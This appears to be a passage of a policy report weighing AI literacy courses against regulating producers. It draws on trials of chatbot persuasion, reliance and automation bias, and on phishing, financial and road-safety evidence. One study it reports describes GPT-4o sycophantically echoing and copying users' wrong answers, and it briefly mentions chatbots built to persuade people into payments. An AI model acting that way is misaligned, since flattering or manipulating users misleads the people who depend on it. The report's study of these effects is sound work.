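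A longer lesson did make people resist a chatbot's appeal for a good cause. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had US adults spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. Participants predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and picked the answers that earned the highest reward. They also saw how a model can come to produce biased or manipulative text. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a particular cause, and one recommended a hotel.

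The lesson lowered the odds that a chatbot would succeed by 42%, though the interval was wide (4% to 65%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 42% drop in odds doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. In the control group, about 32% agreed to pay the chatbot that asked for money for no particular cause. If the lesson had its average effect on that request, about 22% would agree.

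Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for children. Participants may still have been able to tell the requests apart. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had taken the lesson offered more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the other chatbot ($43 against $61). But these groups are small, and everyone knew they wouldn't be spending real money.

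### Appropriate reliance

Someone who ignores everything a chatbot writes will never accept a wrong answer from it, but will also get no use out of it. Researchers therefore look for "appropriate reliance". *To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) defines this as following an AI system's advice when the advice is right and one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. People can fail at this through overreliance, which is accepting wrong output, or through underreliance, which is rejecting right output. A good course reduces overreliance without causing underreliance. A trial that only counts how often people accept wrong answers would give the best score to a course that made people reject all AI output.

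Bo and colleagues tested three changes to how a chatbot presents its advice. They asked 400 people to solve logic problems and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong. One group saw a reminder to check the advice, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third got guidance without a direct answer. These changes generally reduced overreliance, but people also made less use of good advice. Only the reminder improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic problems. In some situations, people gained more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after choosing correctly.

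Whether people more often reject correct AI advice or accept incorrect advice depends on the setting. *Do Students Rely on AI* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 4.1%. A chatbot that is usually right gives students more correct suggestions to ignore, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean they were sceptical.

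Citations can make people more likely to accept a language model's correct answers, but also its wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% of the time with one. Answers with citations may have differed in other ways too. Still, a course that teaches people to look for citations could do harm unless it also gets them to open the source and check whether it supports the answer.

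### Catching wrong answers

The clearest example of a lesson that backfired comes from Estonia. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Beforehand, 19 pupils spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

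| Pupils' decisions | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong recommendation | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Made the right choice overall | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The fall in accepting wrong recommendations could easily be due to chance, while the rise in rejecting correct ones was statistically significant. If both figures were accurate and both mistakes equally harmful, the lesson would help only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 71% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which may be true for a drug dose but not for most homework. These thresholds are very rough because the study had only 36 pupils.

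Across both groups, pupils who rejected a wrong recommendation usually still failed to find the right answer, solving the puzzle in only 22 of 69 cases. Pupils who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more correct ones, so telling people to slow down may not be enough.

Telling people to be suspicious may not work either. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the research programme TRR 318 at Paderborn University, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which participants classified images with the help of AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance. Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance on AI, though the participants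 were university students.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt (the user's question or instruction) would get a good answer. If it didn't, they improved the prompt or asked a follow-up question. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had missed the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

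The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could be due to chance. After accepting a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the other group. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored 11.4 out of 20 on the problems, compared with 10.3 for the other group.

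These results look like appropriate reliance, but Clerc and colleagues can't be sure that the pupils became more selective rather than just more wary. The gap between the groups was larger for weak prompts than for good ones, but not by enough to rule out chance. Which classes attended the workshop also depended on the school's timetable rather than random assignment, so the trained classes may already have been better at science.

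A lesson for adults can change how a chatbot behaves without improving their answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied 60 people with little chatbot experience. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in a hypothetical survival scenario, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it. Their initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that experts had not chosen. GPT-4o tended to recommend more such items when the participant's initial ranking contained more of them.

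All participants in the trial watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then got general advice on writing clear prompts, while the other learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a question, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The trial therefore measured what the specific advice added, not whether AI literacy helps compared with no lesson.

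The specific advice made the assistant much less likely to copy a user's wrong item into exactly the same place in the ranking. The odds of copying fell to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). For example, if the assistant would have copied half of the errors exactly, it would now copy about a fifth. But the group that got the advice had started with more copying, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

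The assistant still carried over as many of the users' errors in total, though in different places, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Learning to ask for criticism is useful, but people can't keep a mistake out of a conversation unless they know they have made it. Training the model to correct users avoids this problem.

A more promising approach is to teach people which questions not to ask a chatbot. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, 2025) randomly assigned Australian adults without a university education to watch an animation, look at a set of images or do neither. The materials, which the researchers developed with members of the public, explained the risks of asking ChatGPT about health. The 592 people in the analysis then rated how likely they were to ask it various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid)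 to 5 (definitely try).

For riskier questions, such as whether their symptoms called for a doctor, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, it was about 3.9 in all three groups. People became more cautious only where the lesson told them to, although their trust in ChatGPT also fell. A rule about which questions to ask is easier to apply than judging each answer, since people can follow it before reading any. But Ayre and colleagues only measured intentions, and a worried person with no doctor available may still ask ChatGPT.

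### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Better judgement among doctors could protect many patients, but bad AI advice can still mislead doctors even after long training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

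The doctors with error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9%, while those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to use ChatGPT. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial didn't include any, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

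Help at the moment of decision seems to provide some benefit beyond training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. For each recommendation, they saw a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

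The traffic light is a tool, so this is evidence for user capacity more than for literacy alone. A hospital that pays for a course but not for such a tool may therefore miss part of the benefit. However, if all the models behind the traffic light make the same mistake, a green light could persuade a doctor who would otherwise have had doubts.

### People who think they know AI

People may become overconfident when they know more about AI, or believe they do. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The AI improved their scores by 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by 4 points. Normally, the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect, but this pattern disappeared when people used AI. HIIT,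 a Finnish research institute, reports in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that people who considered themselves more AI literate tended to overrate their performance.

People rated their own literacy, and someone who overestimates their score on a logic test may well overestimate their knowledge of AI too, so this result doesn't show that courses cause overconfidence. But it is a reason not to judge a course by how much its students say they have learned. In the French school, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems. In the role-playing trial, the lesson raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't explain why they became harder to persuade.

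People who know less about AI are often keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in data from several countries and six further studies. People with lower AI literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities. The link was not due to a belief that AI was more capable or more ethical. Literacy here meant objective knowledge, according to *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI This Study Finds*, ARF's summary for the advertising industry. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that people who take pride in knowing a lot about AI can fail to notice its mistakes.

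Both kinds of people are hard to reach with a voluntary course because they have no obvious reason to think they need one. Companies that fund such courses have a further conflict of interest. Longoni and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and that explaining how it works could make it less appealing.

The most useful skill to teach may be checking AI's answers. Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned participants comparable to early-career office workers to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional resources. AI improved performance on average, but some people gained much more than others. The ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and verify them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan didn't randomly assign this ability, so people who had it may also have differed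 in other ways. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026), a survey of 382 students, similarly links AI literacy to how students rely on AI rather than how much.

### After the experiment ends

None of these trials shows whether a lesson still works a month later. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, and even the French pupils were tested after only two days. The cost of protection depends heavily on how long the effect lasts. A course that costs C$12.40 per student, like Canada's, costs about C$1 per month of protection if the effect lasts a year, but C$12.40 if it lasts only a month. A warning on the screen doesn't have this problem, though people may stop reading it after seeing it many times. Research on phishing training, which teaches staff to recognise fraudulent emails, has a longer record.

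The trials also had low stakes. Participants could lose a bonus or some time, but not their savings. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but one experiment suggests that this effect is limited. In the experiment, reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people could use a model that was usually wrong on the questions they had to answer. Paying participants with AI for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right. Fear could also make people less careful. Researchers can't ethically test whether parents would remember a family password while believing that their child had been kidnapped, so these trials offer little evidence on cases like Del Mastro's.

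The people in the trials are not typical of the public either. Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, of which 10 took part, and Orchinik and Rand excluded more than 450 people who failed attention or bot checks. In ordinary life, inattentive people get warnings too, and some will click past without reading them. Suppose a course stops 20 of every 100 people who finish it from making a serious mistake. If only a quarter of its intended audience finishes it, the course prevents 5 mistakes per 100 people in that audience.

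Researchers mostly measure opinions, puzzle answers and intentions because real losses are too rare to study in small groups. If one in 100 people would otherwise lose money to a fraud and a course halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fraud hit one in 1,000 and the course prevented a tenth of the losses, each group would need about 1.5 million people, more than all the students and teachers Canada hopes to reach. Canada could still learn whether its course has a large effect by opening it to colleges in random order and comparing how much their students lose to fraud. That comparison could not detect a small effect, even if the course prevented enough fraud nationwide to cover its cost.

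## What other fields show about educating users and regulating producers

Other fields faced the choice between educating users and regulating producers earlier, so they have longer records. Employers have taught staff to spot fraudulent emails, and governments have paid for lessons on managing money and driving safely. People in these fields have also tried to make products and systems safer, so that less depends on the user.

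### Fraudulent emails at a hospital

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent its staff fake phishing emails over eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses the results for more than 19,500 employees. The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent each employee one email a month from a set of ten. Employees failed the test if they clicked on the link. In four groups, those who clicked landed on a page of anti-phishing training, while in the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error message.

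All employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it over a year before. Both groups had taken the course, so this comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit from the first one. But earlier studies found that knowledge from security training fades within one to five months, which makes a permanent benefit unlikely.

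The training that followed a click reduced later clicks by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

The value of a 1.7-point drop in the click rate depends on the harm. If 12% of untrained people and 10.3% of trained people click, and an attacker writes to 20 people from one group, training lowers the chance that at least one clicks only from 92% to 89%. That hardly helps a hospital if a single click can let the attacker into its network. But if a scam robs each victim separately, the training prevents about one loss in seven, which could be worth paying for if the training is cheap.

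People completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who had completed an interactive session, which made them answer questions, had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had started one and left. They chose to finish, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation, because employees who finished a static page of advice did no better than those who left it. But finishing the interactive version took more effort, so a different kind of person may have finished it.

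Ho and colleagues also cite two studies by Lain and others. In the first, which covered 14,000 corporate employees over 15 months, those trained after clicking a phishing link did worse than those who received no training. In the second, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing the next test. The benefit may therefore come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists, and a reminder costs much less than a course.

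UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers would rather see organisations spend on two technical measures: two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that won't fill in a password on a fake website, however convincing the email that linked to it. The trial tested neither measure, and neither would stop an employee from downloading malicious software.

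### Two reviews of financial education

Financial education has a longer research record, and reviewers have drawn opposite conclusions from it. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2013) combined 201 studies, 90 of which tested some form of teaching. The teaching explained about 0.1% of the variation in financial behaviors such as saving or staying out of debt. In the 15 studies that assigned people at random, it had no statistically significant effect. The National Endowment for Financial Education helped fund the review and had little reason to want this result.

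People who scored well on tests of financial knowledge managed their money somewhat better. But in the reviewers' own surveys, this link shrank once they accounted for traits such as a habit of planning and confidence in finding information. Similar traits could partly explain why surveys link AI literacy to better use of AI.

The effect of teaching also faded. After about 18 months, even 24 hours of instruction had no detectable effect. An hour of teaching just before a decision had as much effect as 12 hours given ten months earlier. Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend "just in time" education, such as explaining mortgages to someone about to choose one.

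Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (2020; journal version 2022). They combined the results of 76 randomised experiments, which had more than 160,000 participants in total. On average, teaching improved financial behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. In the earlier review's randomised studies, the figure was 0.018.

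Much of the difference comes from newer experiments. The earlier review found only 13 papers with randomised trials. When Kaiser and colleagues applied that review's main statistical assumption to their larger collection, the estimate rose from 0.018 to 0.065.

The rest of the increase came from dropping the earlier review's assumption that every programme had the same true effect, which had let large studies dominate the average. Kaiser and colleagues allowed the true effect to vary, which is more realistic when one programme is a brochure and another a classroom course. This gave smaller studies more influence and raised the estimate to 0.10. Small studies can inflate an average if journals mainly publish the striking ones, but the effect remained positive after a correction for this. Kaiser and colleagues also reported four data errors in the earlier review and could not exactly reproduce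 its result.

The two reviews also express their results in units that make them look further apart than they are. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which, when squared, means that it explains about 0.25% of the variation in behaviour. This is more than the 0.1% that Fernandes and colleagues found across all their teaching studies, but it is small. An effect of this size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Whether that justifies a course depends mainly on what the course costs, and half of the estimates came from programmes with at least seven hours of teaching.

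Kaiser and colleagues found less fading than the earlier review. The average effect on behaviour was 0.099 when researchers measured it within six months and 0.071 when they waited longer. In the seven experiments that waited at least two years, it was 0.057, still above zero. These averages come mostly from different programmes, not from repeated measurements of the same people, and Kaiser and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the benefits last.

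### Drivers, cars and seat belts

Road safety offers the sharpest contrast between teaching and redesign. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes*, by Ker, Roberts and colleagues, reviewed trials of further training for licensed drivers. The review, done for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research, found no evidence that the training prevented crashes or injuries. Some outcomes had close to 300,000 participants, enough to rule out even a modest benefit with reasonable precision. Pre-licence education can improve driving performance, but it has not reduced crashes either. These findings don't show that people could drive safely without learning how. The trials tested extra teaching, which is also what most AI literacy courses offer people who already use chatbots.

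The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and has studied their effects since 1975. NHTSA's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The agency's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimated that more than 860,000 deaths were prevented from 1968 to 2019.

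In Kahane's method, the agency used crash records to compare deaths in cars built just before and just after each new technology arrived, and then combined the results. Of every 1,000 drivers killed in a certain type of frontal crash in cars with 1960 technology, 879 would still have died if the cars had had energy-absorbing steering columns, 510 if the drivers had also worn modern seat belts, and 381 if the cars had also had air bags.

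Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that safer vehicles and greater use of belts cut the risk to 44% of its earlier level, and that everything else, including better roads, emergency medicine, drink-driving laws and a smaller share of young drivers, cut it to 43%. Multiplying the two gives the 19% of the 1960 rate that remained.

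*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety technology cost just over $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019 and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. Most of the benefit is the value placed on longer and healthier lives. Economic savings alone, such as avoided medical care and lost work, were $3.7 trillion, about 3.5 times the cost. Manufacturers adopted some of the technology voluntarily, and Simons and colleagues attribute 63% of the net benefit to the government's requirements.

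The evidence for vehicle standards is less rigorous than the evidence against driver education, because the agency was evaluating its own standards and nobody randomly assigned people to safer cars. But the estimated benefit of the standards is so large that only a very large error would reverse the comparison.

The case for product rules is less simple for seat belts, which protect people only when fastened. Belts saved more than 330,000 of the lives in Kahane's estimate, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The federal government required belts in cars by 1968, but no state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, as ABC 17 News recounts. Between 1984 and 1988, such laws led millions of people to use belts that had been in their cars for years, producing the only abrupt improvement in Kahane's index of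 vehicle risk. Belt use rose from below 60% in 1984 to 86% by 2012.

Seat belts therefore needed a design rule, a law requiring people to wear them and, eventually, a habit of doing so. Publicity campaigns also helped, but Simons and colleagues did not estimate their cost, so the $1 trillion does not include it.

Published test results have also made cars safer by giving manufacturers a reason to improve them. IIHS, a US crash-testing institute funded by its member companies, estimates that manufacturers' responses to its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. It compares a benefit of $538bn with $600m in member contributions, a ratio of nearly 900 to one. That ratio excludes what manufacturers spent redesigning their cars, so the true return is lower. Still, a tester without legal powers can change a product if buyers pay attention to its results.

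### Changing the players or changing the rules

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about two decades on measures to help individuals save more, eat better and use less energy. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), they concluded that focusing on individuals had been a mistake. The "i-frame" treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, and the "s-frame" as a matter of the system in which people act. They compare this to a game, where an i-frame measure helps the players play better and an s-frame measure changes the rules.

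They argue that i-frame measures, such as information, education and "nudges", have had disappointingly modest results. Nudges steer choices without restricting them, for example by enrolling customers in a green energy tariff unless they opt out. They also argue that attention to individuals draws support away from changes to the system. Companies that oppose taxes or regulation have a reason to encourage this. Fossil fuel companies, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint. The criticism that AI literacy shifts blame to users rests on similar reasoning.

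The journal published the article with replies from other researchers, which Chater and Loewenstein quote and answer in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* Cass Sunstein, who helped popularize nudges and worked in the White House, said he had never seen a nudge displace a stronger policy. He added that a list of 100 reasons why system reform is lacking on something like climate change would not include researchers' enthusiasm for i-frame measures. Chater and Loewenstein agree that this enthusiasm is not a leading cause, but they say other senior policymakers have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge weakened support for reform. We can't tell from either side's recollections how often this happens.

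Experiments provide a little more evidence. Loewenstein and two colleagues had found that support for a carbon tax fell when people learned of a green energy nudge, but not when people also learned how little the nudge was likely to achieve. Sunstein dismisses such surveys as "unreliable non-evidence". Two other critics, Zhao and Chen, cite a review that found no systematic tendency for one environmentally friendly behaviour to discourage another. This evidence is relevant but indirect, since a person could recycle more and still lose interest in a carbon tax.

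Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author on nudges, objected that researchers can test only what officials let them try, so weak results from letters and leaflets don't show what bolder behavioural measures could do. Chater and Loewenstein reply that the same limits apply to the policies governments can adopt. They also point out that randomised trials suit i-frame measures much better than system-wide ones, because a government can send a letter to half the population but usually can't change a system for half of it. A funder who counts only randomised evidence will therefore tend to favour education, even when its measured effects are small.

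Johnson and Dana raised probably the most serious objection for anyone deciding about AI. They accept that regulation changes behaviour more than nudging does, but argue that this makes bad regulation more dangerous. Powerful interests often shape the rules, and a bad rule can harm everyone it covers, whereas a bad nudge wastes some money. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the worst rules are often written by opponents of change, and want behavioural scientists to help design better ones and build support for them. Their hope is reasonable, but it doesn't help a funder estimate how likely a given rule is to be good.

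Many of the commentators said that governments need both kinds of measure, and Chater and Loewenstein say they agree. They still worry that policymakers will adopt an i-frame measure in the hope of avoiding a harder decision. Seat belts show how the two kinds can fit together. Under Chater and Loewenstein's definition, the laws of the 1980s count as a change to the rules, even though they worked by changing what individual drivers did. The road record is therefore evidence against relying on lessons alone, but not against requiring users to act.

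### How well the comparisons fit AI

The three fields differ from one another, and from AI, in ways that affect what a funder can learn from them.

| Field | Does the product stay the same? | Does anyone try to defeat the protection? | Can researchers count the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Email does, but the lures change | Yes | Clicks easily, the resulting losses less so |
| Personal finance | No, new kinds of loan and pension appear | Sellers sometimes gain from bad choices | Mostly, though some losses take decades to appear |
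| Road safety | Largely | No | Yes |
| AI | No | In fraud and hacking, but not in honest errors | For a few harms |

Cloned-voice fraud most resembles phishing, because criminals can change their methods when one stops working. The hospital trial is evidence against courses that teach people to recognise fakes, but weaker evidence against a family password or a habit of ringing back, which don't depend on spotting a fake. The closest equivalents to the password manager are payment holds and caller verification, which work even when the victim believes the caller.

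When a chatbot gives wrong medical advice by mistake, no one is trying to deceive the user, so personal finance is a better guide. Research on financial education suggests that lessons can improve people's behaviour slightly, and that advice works best shortly before a decision. This favours showing a warning when someone asks about a drug dose, rather than offering a general course months earlier.

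The road safety record is encouraging for rules on developers, but it is harder to apply to AI. Follow-up studies found that seat belts and air bags stayed about as effective as they were at first, so each device went on saving lives for decades. Safeguards on AI models have no such record, and AISI keeps finding ways round them. But a developer can change a chatbot for all its users within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas safer cars had to replace old ones gradually.

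Car buyers also had a personal interest in what the standards required. About 99% of the people saved, by Kahane's estimate, were travelling in cars and light trucks, so manufacturers could sell safety to the people it protected. Many people harmed by AI did not choose the product, so voluntary improvements will probably do less for them than they did for motorists, which strengthens the case for rules.

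But a rule also has to require something that works. Engineers had built seat belts before the government required them, and tests could show that they worked. Some AI safeguards are similarly concrete, such as a consent check for voice cloning. The most capable models have no comparable safeguard yet, and rules such as California's require developers to publish safety plans. These plans may lead to better safeguards, but nobody has measured how much harm they prevent.

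AI differs most from road safety in how easily its harms can be measured. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 39,254 deaths on US roads that year, and the agency used records like these to carry out 82 evaluations of vehicle technologies and standards over four decades. Regulators could do similar evaluations for some AI harms if banks, hospitals and police recorded them consistently. Emotional dependence and political persuasion are much harder to count. A biological attack might never happen, or might happen once with enormous losses, so regulators can't wait for data on deaths before judging which safeguards work.

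## What happens when AI changes faster than laws and schools

Vehicle regulators could spend decades collecting crash records because cars changed slowly. AI models change within months, while a new law or school curriculum usually takes years. Legal scholars call this widening gap the pacing problem. Legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to revise their rules, and court cases take a long time. As a result, some products are covered only by rules written for an earlier technology, or by none.

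Acting faster would help only if regulators knew what to do, and early on they often don't. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow", partly because people and companies depend on the technology. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because AI develops quickly, spreads across many sectors and is hard to inspect.

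### When control catches up

Regulation can still work despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mostly about environmental and safety rules, argues that forty years of experience refute the dilemma's strictest form. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but the rules did catch up. This was possible because new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Similarly, voice-cloning fraud still ends in an ordinary money transfer, so a regulator can require a payment hold without knowing how the software works.

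The article also counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes, although their accidents are hard to predict. A fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, has a similar advantage as long as there are few of them. But the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description well. Catching up late is also acceptable only if the early damage is bearable, which may be true of many frauds but is not true of an engineered epidemic.

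Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to change later. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when people make mistakes. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* objects that this risks acting too late. For open-weight models, his advice favours caution before release, because publishing a model's weights, unlike withholding them, can't be undone.

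### The argument for literacy first

If regulators are too slow, a government could put its money into education instead. This argument assumes both that regulation can't keep up with AI and that education can. In a Jerusalem Post op-ed, the chief of staff at the AI company Lightricks comes close to making this argument, saying that education should take priority because people will need to think critically, AI is already changing work, and the questions facing regulators are too big.

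The op-ed's main example of slow regulation is a threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The op-ed notes that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta have crossed this line since the EU introduced it. But the threshold exists to catch the most powerful models, so crossing it doesn't mean the rule has failed. The rule would fail if it caught so many ordinary models that regulators wasted their time, or if it missed dangerous models trained with less computation, which becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. To keep the threshold current, the Act lets the European Commission change it without a new law.

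The writer accepts that regulation isn't obsolete. The op-ed also describes telling users of a Lightricks product that they are responsible for how they use it and will be removed from the platform if they abuse it. Removal is a control imposed by the developer, and it works on people who don't want to learn.

Salinas, in *In the absence of AI regulation, AI literacy is necessary*, written for the think tank ORF America, argues more narrowly that Americans need AI literacy because the US leaves AI largely unregulated. She doesn't claim that education can keep pace with AI or should be funded first. Her examples show why literacy can't replace rules. Most facial recognition software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than white people, and a hospital model failed to detect 67% of sepsis cases. A wrongly arrested man or a patient with sepsis couldn't have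 prevented these errors by taking a course on AI. Salinas wants knowledge of AI to spread beyond experts so that more people can take part in debates about it. This could lead to better regulation, but it would take time.

### How fast education can move

Schools face delays too. The OECD's *What Students Learn Matters* divides the delay into the time it takes to recognise that a curriculum needs to change, to agree on a plan, and to get the new material into classrooms. If these steps took one, two and two years, the first pupils would get the lesson five years after the need arose. Even the op-ed's writer recalls teachers who distrusted online research and says that students often adopted new tools before their teachers did.

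*More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports that most US high school students say they use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, for schoolwork. In a survey of 693 educators by Education Week (2025), half of teachers had received at least one training session on AI, up from 13% in 2023. That is rapid growth, but one session is little training, and reaching half of teachers took nearly three years from the release of ChatGPT. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models less than four years after that release, though it has postponed other rules. On this rough comparison, education hasn't been much faster than law.

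The delay is longer in poorer school districts. A survey by the research organisation RAND, reported by K-12 Dive, found that 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones.

Adults are harder to reach because most have no teacher. Canada's national initiative, which includes a course for the general public, began almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. Employers can make staff attend a course, but the hospital phishing trial showed how little attention people may give it.

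### The school bans of 2026

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted their students' use of generative AI. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium up to 8th grade (about age 13 or 14), which affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of those in the city's public schools (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles blocked the tools on district devices for about 378,000 students of all ages (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

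Both districts had changed course before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it the next month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. In March 2026 New York proposed leaving most decisions about student use to teachers, but shelved the plan after a backlash. A New York pupil who started 6th grade in 2022 has seen a ban, an official welcome and new restrictions before finishing 10th grade.

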